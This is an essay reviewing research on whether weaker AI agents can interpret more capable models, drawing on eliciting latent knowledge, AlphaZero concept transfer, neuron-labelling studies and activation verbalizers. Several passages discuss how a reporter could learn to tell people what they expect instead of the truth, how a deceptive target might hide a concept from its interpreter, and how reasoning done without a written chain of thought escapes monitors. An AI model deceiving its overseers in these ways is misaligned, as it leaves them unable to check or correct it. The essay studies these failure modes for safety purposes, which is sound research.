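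Some more modest tasks are easy. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on a given input, along with a single neuron whose removal breaks it. An agent can remove neurons one at a time and stop just before the output changes. This requires no judgement, and in GPT-2 XL it would take at most 307,200 runs. Another is to find the neurons that respond to every example in one set and to none in another, which is close to what labelling a feature requires. A weak agent can do both tasks as well as a strong one. But the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, and may not match the network on untested inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits looked faithful to their model in one test and failed in another.

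### Concepts the interpreter lacks

L\* and its target share an alphabet, so the learner already has every letter the target uses. But a model more capable than its interpreter might well use concepts the interpreter doesn't have. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known treatment of this problem. The Alignment Research Center, which published it, describes the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Philosophers would call each of these models an *ontology*, the set of things in terms of which it describes the world.

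Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that will follow. The system then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond whatever happens. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues want a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and truthfully answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

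The natural way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where people know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues illustrate how this could fail by supposing that the human and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter, which they call the *direct translator*, searches these points for the diamond, then gives the human category for its location. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

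On the easy cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so their training scores are equal and training is not guaranteed to produce the direct translator, which is the honest one. On the hard cases, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in labelling the easy cases, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

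The argument applies equally if a weaker AI replaces the human. A verbalizer that learns from a weak agent's labels could report what that agent would have guessed. The wider the capability gap, the fewer cases the agent can label reliably.

The example is also somewhat reassuring, because the human never has to think in coordinates. "Where is the diamond?" is a question in human terms, and a coarse answer is good enough. A weaker interpreter can often ask its question in its own vocabulary, as long as someone can find the translation, which may be easy if the two models happen to organise their concepts alike. In the worst case, the fact that matters has no counterpart in the interpreter's vocabulary, not even a coarse one, and the interpreter has to learn a new concept from a system more capable than itself.

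### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Researchers have tried to interpret AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess purely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

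Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the better one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. To find candidate concepts, the researchers compared its activations along the continuation it chose with those along continuations it rejected, and computed sparse vectors (ones with few non-zero entries) that separated the two at every step.

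Two stages of filtering removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts. In the first, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of a concept's positions and tested it on others. They chose a version that rarely agreed with the final one on those positions, and kept the concept only if it helped this student more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second stage tested for novelty by rebuilding each remaining concept's vector from the patterns of activation that occur in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those that occur in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

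The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in total |
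|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

Each phase had a third of the puzzles, so this works out to 13 of 52 correct before and 24 of 52 after.

In one of the successes, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for that concept at first and two later. Another concept, playing for space while behind on material, was not learned. A grandmaster solved one puzzle before the lesson but failed another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players give more weight to material and king safety than AlphaZero does, and may need more examples to unlearn this.

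The sample is tiny and the grandmasters had no control group. The study compared the AI student's progress against a baseline of random positions, but no grandmaster trained on random AlphaZero games, so some of their improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The later puzzles may also have been easier. However, the scoring was strict, since grandmasters got no credit when they mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which sometimes happened.

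Even so, this is a real case of weaker minds learning something from a much stronger system, with the capability gap measured in chess strength. It supports the threshold view because the researchers extracted the concepts by solving an optimisation problem, which didn't require them to understand the concepts or play chess at AlphaZero's level. The grandmasters' skill was needed only to learn the concepts.

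But this doesn't show that a weak interpreter can learn any concept. The first filter selected for concepts that another network could learn quickly, and the pupils were among the best players in the world. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same lesson. The grandmasters also learned to choose moves, which doesn't mean they could explain what AlphaZero computes. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warns that such labels oversimplify. An investigating agent that outputs a one-line description would lose most of a concept like that, and might do better to provide a set of examples.

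### The target as teacher

Unlike AlphaZero, which couldn't discuss its moves with the grandmasters, a language model can hold a conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability to have the target model teach its interpreter. The agent in "agentic interpretability" is the model under study, not the investigator. Over a long conversation, the target would work out what the interpreter knows, offer explanations without waiting for the right question, and adjust them as the interpreter improves.

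The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can manage with guidance but not alone. Kim and colleagues imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and sets positional puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. It could also introduce a new word for a concept with no human word, then use it in conversation until the learner understands it. For an interpreter that is missing a concept, this is more promising than a fixed set of labels. It remains a proposal, and the paper's examples are hypothetical.

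Kim and colleagues want to help people keep up with AI, but much of their proposal could also apply to a weaker AI agent as the pupil. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing the method, because people are expensive to test and differ a lot in what they know. They also propose a test of whether a lesson worked, and an AI pupil could take it thousands of times. If the concept is "requests this model would refuse", the learner predicts whether the model will refuse each new request, and the experimenter compares those predictions with what the model does.

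All of this depends on a cooperative target. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend inspecting a model's internals directly for high-stakes work such as auditing it for deception. Even a cooperative target can fail as a teacher, because models often can't explain why they do well on one task and badly on another, much as native speakers usually can't explain the grammar of their language.

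For targets that might deceive, they suggest questioning the model while researchers switch off or amplify its components. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers can see. This might work, but someone has to spot the inconsistency, which is harder for a weaker agent when the target is better than it is at telling a coherent story. The prediction test can also miss deception, because it only checks whether the agent has learned the concepts that the target chose to teach, and a target with something to hide could leave one out.

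## Do larger models get harder to interpret?

A larger model has more parts, each part may be harder to understand, and the parts may interact in more ways. A developer can deal with more parts by running more copies of the weaker agent. Harder parts are a worse problem, because if an agent can't recognise a concept, more copies of it can't either. Any one interaction may be easy for an agent to test, but there are too many to test them all, and the hardness theorems rule out a guaranteed shortcut for some versions of the search. People who say that larger models are harder or easier to interpret have usually measured only one of these three differences.

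### Counting the parts

Gemma 3 is a family of open language models from Google. The smallest has 270 million parameters and 36,864 neurons (18 layers of 2,048). The largest has 27 billion parameters and 1,333,248 neurons (62 layers of 21,504). So the largest has 100 times as many parameters and 36 times as many neurons.

Not all of these neurons matter for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many a model needs per token. The test keeps the neurons that respond most strongly to each token, sets the others to zero, and checks how much the model's loss (a measure of how far off its predictions are) goes up. When the loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. Although the share fell, the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other model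 families showed the same pattern.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, the number of neurons needed to account for a prediction grew more slowly than the number of parameters. An agent would still have to consider about twenty times as many neurons for one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model as for one of the smallest. If each neuron is as easy to understand in the larger model, twenty times as many copies of the agent could interpret them in the same time. The test can't show whether the neurons are equally easy to understand, because it ranks them by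 strength and doesn't measure what they respond to.

### Explanation scores that fell with size

Bills and colleagues' project to label neurons automatically produced early, discouraging evidence on how hard each part of a model is to interpret. Explanation scores "plummet" as the target model grows, as Atkinson and Feucht put it, and a larger explainer raises them only slowly. Larger simulators also did better, but they didn't reach human performance.

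Most explanations scored poorly even when GPT-4 was explaining the far weaker GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI reported that humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4. If these trends held generally, a weaker agent would do worse both because its target is large and because it is a poor explainer.

But scores can fall for reasons that have little to do with a model's size itself. OpenAI suggested that the later layers might be harder to explain. The method also used short descriptions, and some neurons may do too much for a short description to cover.

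Another possibility is that a single neuron is the wrong thing to explain. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for directions that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to better match the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The model, layer and explainer were the same, so the choice of unit made a large difference. However, the search optimized for high scores, and the model may not use a direction just because it is easy to describe.

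The usual explanation for why neurons were hard to interpret was *superposition*, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the resulting expectation that larger models would be harder to interpret because they represent more features.

### Olah's valley

Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to study vision networks neuron by neuron, conjectured that as models get stronger, they become harder to understand at first and then easier. A very simple model is easy to understand because it does little. A somewhat stronger model can't represent the right concepts, so it relies on a mixture of bad shortcuts that is more complicated than the right answer would be. An even stronger model can represent the right concepts, which people find easier to recognise.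 The difficult middle stretch became known as the Valley of Confused Abstractions.

In a comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah gave examples from image recognition. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no layers between input and output, but very hard to understand if it has one such "hidden" layer. Large digit-reading networks of the kind designed for images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a stronger network trained on photographs, is noticeably clearer, and its successor InceptionV1 is clearer still.

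Olah asked people not to take the curve too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and his observations weren't systematic. He also suggested other explanations for the pattern. Small datasets may encourage networks to memorise individual cases, which could make their neurons hard to interpret, or the later networks may have less superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision.

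Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the conjecture applies to language models. He pointed out that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that today's large language models may still be in the valley. That could be true, but the same reply could be made about any model that people find hard to interpret, so testing the conjecture requires an independent way to tell where the valley ends.

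The author also wondered whether a model might become so powerful that its concepts were again hard to extract. If so, a weaker agent would probably have difficulty extracting them sooner than a stronger one, because it has fewer concepts of its own to match against the model's.

Systematic measurements in vision haven't found the improvement that Olah's examples might suggest. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) used perception experiments to test how well people could understand 767 units in nine models. Across more than 130,000 responses, it found no effect of model size or dataset size on interpretability. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest ones looked harder.

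Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, made heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. They then checked whether the heatmaps fell on the right region, such as the infected part of a lung in an X-ray. The study covered 11 models with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, and five ways of making the heatmaps. In most comparisons, the smaller models' heatmaps were as good or better. Some models predicted accurately even though almost none of the heatmap fell on the right region. The study tested explanations for individual answers, so it can't show whether a neuron in a larger model is harder to label.

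If scale makes individual units neither easier nor harder to understand, a weaker agent only has more work to do on a larger model. The apparent decline in interpretability in the newest vision models is more worrying, but their designs changed along with their size, so size may not be the cause.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread much of the early evidence, and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. Cammarata, who started the neuron-labelling project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped to establish the view that networks are tangled.

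In 2023, the OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. The essay contrasts this with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. From these, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

Neurons in models like Qwen3 can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as one pole. A neuron that responds positively to one subject and negatively to an unrelated one can therefore count as two clean poles. This is reasonable if the two signs have different functions, but 90% clean poles is a weaker result than 90% clean neurons. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in 81% of neurons.

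The two figures also come from different models, tools and standards for what counts as interpretable, so they can't show that neurons became fifty times clearer as models grew. But they suggest that the low scores of 2023 were due to the methods of the time as well as the networks.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on judgements about how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it and what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could count these as one thing or several. The audit tool also marked some of this neuron's activations as unrelated. It looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons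 did not look like arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He presents the overall score as a rough indication of what a network is like, and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

His own answer is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated. An agent that could inspect earlier versions of the model might find the connection without much insight.

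Cammarata's strongest evidence about size comes from vision models. After fixing problems in InceptionV1's design, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a better comparison than 1.7% against 90% because the versions share a design.

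It also shows how parts could become harder for a weak agent to interpret even if every neuron has exactly one job. An agent needs very little knowledge to label a general car neuron. To label a neuron for one particular model of car, it has to know that car exists, or at least see what the examples share. Interpreting a network with more specialised neurons may therefore require more knowledge.

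The essay also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper. If these results hold up, individual neurons would stay legible even in some of the largest current models, which would be very good news for weaker agents. But the companion paper's main study is of a much smaller model.

### Testing the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. This model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token.

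When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai took its limit from this result. The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model told passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from removing them that a perfect replacement could have undone. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

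These results are much better than those from 2023, and the replacement test is the most convincing because it measures an effect on the model. 95% is easier to reach than it sounds, since random text contains few near misses that would expose a slightly wrong description. Any current frontier agent would also be far more capable than this target, so the results can't show how an agent weaker than its target would do.

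inneratom-ai disputes how clean the model is. Goodfire's measurement left out an expert that is always switched on. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% when only the chosen experts count. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

An expert's neurons may look very selective partly because the router sends them only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method and found neurons almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

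Another objection concerns the texts used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers need explanations that still work in unfamiliar situations. It suggests trying cases such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The tests should also include rare triggers for dangerous behaviour, since ordinary text is unlikely to contain them.

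Shone and Dunlap (2026) give Cammarata's view partial support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

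Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects neurons to be fairly clean, because representing several features in each one would create too much interference. She still expects features to be compressed in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. If she is right, an agent would find neurons less tangled than the residual stream, where its tools may still have to separate overlapping features. She adds that a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression, so a larger model could be less tangled than a smaller one trained to do the same things.

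### How the parts combine

Legible neurons are not enough to explain a model's answer, because the answer depends on many neurons working together. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. It also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, while Nanda finds it interesting but no major change to the overall picture. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

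Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because good labels for single neurons aren't enough to explain how the model makes its decisions.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of neurons. A neuron's output can influence neurons in every later layer, so any two neurons in different layers might interact. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 642 million such pairs. The largest has about 874 billion, nearly 1,400 times as many, although it has only 36 times as many neurons. The number of groups of three or more neurons grows even faster.

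The two neurons in most pairs probably have little effect on each other, and an agent can limit itself to the neurons that matter for a particular token. This reduces the work, but if the number of those neurons rises 20.5-fold, as it did in Gemma 3, the number of pairs among them still rises about 420-fold. About twenty times as many copies of the agent could label the neurons in the same time as before, but testing every pair would take about 420 times as many.

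Factual knowledge is one case where the interactions look manageable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A weak agent could therefore often work out what the neurons are doing. It could still misread an experiment, since switching off just one of them will usually leave the answer unchanged.

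An agent with a narrow question can ignore most of the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move in this direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems that bear on AI safety. For a question like "Does this model know that it is being tested?", whether the agent can find the relevant interactions matters much more than how many interactions there are in total. In a larger model, it has to find them among many more irrelevant ones.

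### Models built to be interpretable

All the studies so far tried to understand models after developers had trained them for performance. The company Guide Labs instead makes interpretability part of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B.

They first label the training text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. They then add a concept module just before the part of the model that chooses the next token. It writes the model's final activation as a sum of three parts,

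*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

where *k̂* contains concepts from the library, *û* contains further concepts that the model has discovered for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The last step from activation to output is linear, so the contributions of the three parts to a token's score add up exactly. Someone can therefore see how much of a prediction came from named concepts.

Guide Labs trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and measured how accurately the module detected concepts, how separate it kept the known and discovered ones, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how well the learned concepts matched their human labels. All four improved with scale. The company fitted each to a curve of the form

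*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A C*^(−β)

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *e* is the value that the measure approaches as *C* grows, and *A* and β set how far away it starts and how fast it gets there. If β were 0.1, to take an invented value, a thousandfold increase in computing power would halve the remaining distance to *e*. Curves fitted to smaller models predicted three of Steerling-8B's four measures closely, and the model did better than predicted on the fourth, the separation of known and discovered concepts.

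Detection and separation improved mainly with more parameters, while the match with human labels improved mainly with more training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer who doubles the parameters with the same compute has to halve the text. The larger model would then detect concepts better, but its concepts might match human labels less well. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in how easy they are to interpret, which a curve based on compute alone doesn't show.

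The method is attractive for a weaker agent because the library stays the same as the model grows. An agent that understands the 33,000 concepts for a small model already understands them for a large one. It still has to interpret the discovered concepts in *û*, and anything the model learns that has no place in the library will have to go into *û* or ε. The module also sits at the end of the network, so it breaks down the final activation without explaining how the earlier layers produced it.

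Training a model this way seems to reduce its performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Madsen and colleagues found that the performance loss from the concept module didn't grow with scale. But 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the result applies only to models trained this way, so an agent studying a conventionally trained frontier model gets none of these advantages.

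### Capability without size

A model can also become harder to interpret because it is more capable, whether or not it is larger. One sign is how much it can do without writing out its reasoning. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. This suits a weak agent well because it only has to read text, not activations.

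Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey gives this as one reason for the team to develop monitoring that inspects activations directly. OpenAI researchers similarly judged GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings compare successive models, which differ in training and may also differ in size, so they can't isolate the effect of adding parameters.

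Suppose an older model solves a problem in five written steps and a newer one solves it with none. An agent studying the older model can read the steps and test whether each one affects the answer. With the newer model, the agent has to find the intermediate results in the activations, work out what they mean and show that the model used them. This is much harder, even if both models have the same number of neurons and every neuron has a single, clear meaning, because the newer model carries out the steps through interactions inside the network instead of writing them down.

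## Can a smaller model describe what is inside a larger one?

If a model reasons without writing anything down, an agent studying it needs a way to turn activations into words. A smaller model could compare texts on which a feature was active and describe what they have in common, or it could take the activation itself as input and describe what it contains. Comparing texts is the older and simpler method, and it works on a target model of any size. Using the activation as input is harder because two models rarely store information in the same way, but researchers have tested this method with a model smaller than its target.

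### Labelling features from examples

In July 2024, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released a cheaper version of OpenAI's method for labeling neurons. The explainer reads passages with markers around the words that activated a feature, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and writes a description, which here might be "idioms".

EleutherAI compared how well different models could describe features from a dictionary of about 132,000 GPT-2 features. Each model described 350 of them, and a researcher described 35 by hand. Better models wrote better descriptions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet somewhat ahead of open models, and the models' descriptions resembled the researcher's. But GPT-2 was far weaker than the models describing it. Descriptions of features in Llama 3 8B, a stronger model than GPT-2, scored lower. EleutherAI suggested that the dictionary for Llama might be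 too small, or that its features might need more complex descriptions, which would be harder for a weak model to write.

Reasoning step by step or seeing which words a feature makes more likely usually didn't help explainers. They tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions. But seeing those words was sometimes essential. One feature was active on punctuation and words like prepositions, which seemed to have nothing in common until the explainer saw that the feature made "she", "her" and "herself" more likely.

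EleutherAI saved most of the money on scoring. It only asked a model which passages activate the feature, or which passages have markers around the words that activate it, whereas OpenAI's simulator had to predict the feature's activation on every token. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the cost of scoring a million features from $96,000 to $2,540. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

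The price per feature doesn't depend on the target's size, so the total cost is proportional to the number of features. At July 2024 prices, writing and scoring a million descriptions cost $285 with GPT-4o mini, a small model, and $5,940 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The dictionary that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, or 4.2 million in total. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical model with 100 layers and a million features per layer.

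| Target | Features | Cost with GPT-4o mini | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 million | $430 | $8,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 million | $1,200 | $24,900 |
| Invented large model | 100 million | $28,500 | $594,000 |

A company that trains frontier models could easily afford any of these. The table leaves out the cost of running the target and training its dictionary, which does grow with the target's size.

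Also in 2024, the research lab Transluce fine-tuned an explainer with only 8 billion parameters for this kind of work. Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Transluce, later used the lab's method to train their simulator. Both projects are more than two years old, and a developer could probably get better labels for less money today.

So cost isn't a strong reason to use a weak explainer, and the main worry is still that it will miss concepts it lacks. If a feature is active wherever a mathematical proof implicitly assumes its own conclusion, a weak explainer might label it "mathematical text", no matter how many examples it is given.

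### Passing an activation from one model to another

A verbalizer doesn't need example texts once it has been through training. Li and colleagues train one as follows:

1. They take a feature's direction *v*, a list of numbers, from the target.
2. They multiply *v* by a grid of numbers Π, called a *projection*, which produces a list of the length that the explainer uses for its own tokens.
3. They insert the result into the explainer's prompt as if it were a word, and ask what it encodes.
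4. They compare the answer with a known description, such as "city names", and adjust both Π and the explainer to make that description more likely.

As a toy example, suppose the target uses lists of three numbers and the explainer uses lists of two. Π then has two rows of three numbers, say (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). If *v* is (2, 1, 1), the explainer receives (3, 2). Training must find useful values for the six numbers in Π. If the explainer's lists are as long as the target's, it doesn't need a projection.

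Π normally starts out random, so at first the explainer receives noise. Li and colleagues also tried training Π before using any descriptions. They ran both models on the same text and trained Π to turn the target's activation on each token into the explainer's own activation on that token.

The table repeats the simulator scores given earlier for explainers of Llama-3.1-8B and adds other explainers and a third test. "Differences" are one activation minus another, such as Paris's minus Rome's.

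| Explainer | Features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random Π | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained Π | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

The 70-billion-parameter explainer needed the pre-trained projection to match the copy of Llama-3.1-8B on features, and even then it did far worse on whole activations. All the explainers had learned only from single features, so whole activations, which mix many features, were unfamiliar to them. The Llama-3.1-8B copy still did well on them, but the larger model did worse than copying the label of the most similar known feature in the same layer.

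Qwen3-8B is as large as the target but comes from a different developer, so size can't explain its result. It also learned more slowly than the Llama explainer. With 0.8% of the training data, Qwen reached 35% of its final performance, while the Llama explainer reached 71%.

Every explainer in this study was at least as large as its target, so the results can't show that a small explainer would do well. Another of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that a model's low ability can outweigh its privileged access to itself. They trained models to predict how a target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 18% of these predictions exactly right for itself, while Qwen3-8B got 33% exactly right for Llama.

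### Small readers and larger targets

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), by researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and elsewhere, tests whether small models can interpret the activations of larger ones. It builds on *activation oracles*, verbalizers that answer free-form questions about an activation, such as "What was this person's profession?" An activation oracle normally reads activations from a copy of itself, but the new system lets one verbalizer read activations from other models too.

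It uses an *adapter*, a small network that turns each activation into 64 artificial tokens, instead of a single projection. The researchers first freeze the verbalizer and train the adapter until the verbalizer can reconstruct the target's input text from the activation alone. They then train the adapter and some added weights in the verbalizer on about 950,000 questions and answers. The verbalizer receives the question and the converted activation but never the text. In one test, the target is given a text stating that Bacqueville is a commune in Normandy in northern France, and the verbalizer has to answer which country "this place" is in.

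One of the scores, token F1, measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of words in the answer that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that it includes. If the correct answer is "military veterans" and the verbalizer writes "veterans", *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Another score, BERTScore, compares meanings instead of exact words. The table gives averages over 1,500 questions. The first four rows have a verbalizer smaller than its target, with size measured in parameters.

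| Verbalizer | Target | Target's size relative to verbalizer | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 13× | 0.250 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yi-1.5-34B | 8.5× | 0.310 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 3× | 0.280 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 2× | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | 1× | 0.276 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 0.294 | 0.368 |
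| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6× | 0.309 | 0.388 |

Larger targets weren't harder to read. Qwen3-4B did best on the largest of its four targets, and slightly better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one. The verbalizer's size mattered more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the BERTScore fell from 0.388 with a 14-billion-parameter verbalizer to 0.323 with the smallest, although the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions scored about the same. The drop for small verbalizers was largest on questions about specific facts and small on broad ones, such as the topic or mood of a text.

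Privileged access also mattered much less than in Li and colleagues' study. When Llama-3.1-8B read its own activations with this method, its BERTScore was 0.379, only 0.010 higher than Qwen3-4B's. Qwen3-4B did slightly better than an activation oracle built from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.362. The training probably explains much of this, since the new system's adapter is much larger than a single matrix and works with whole activations from the start.

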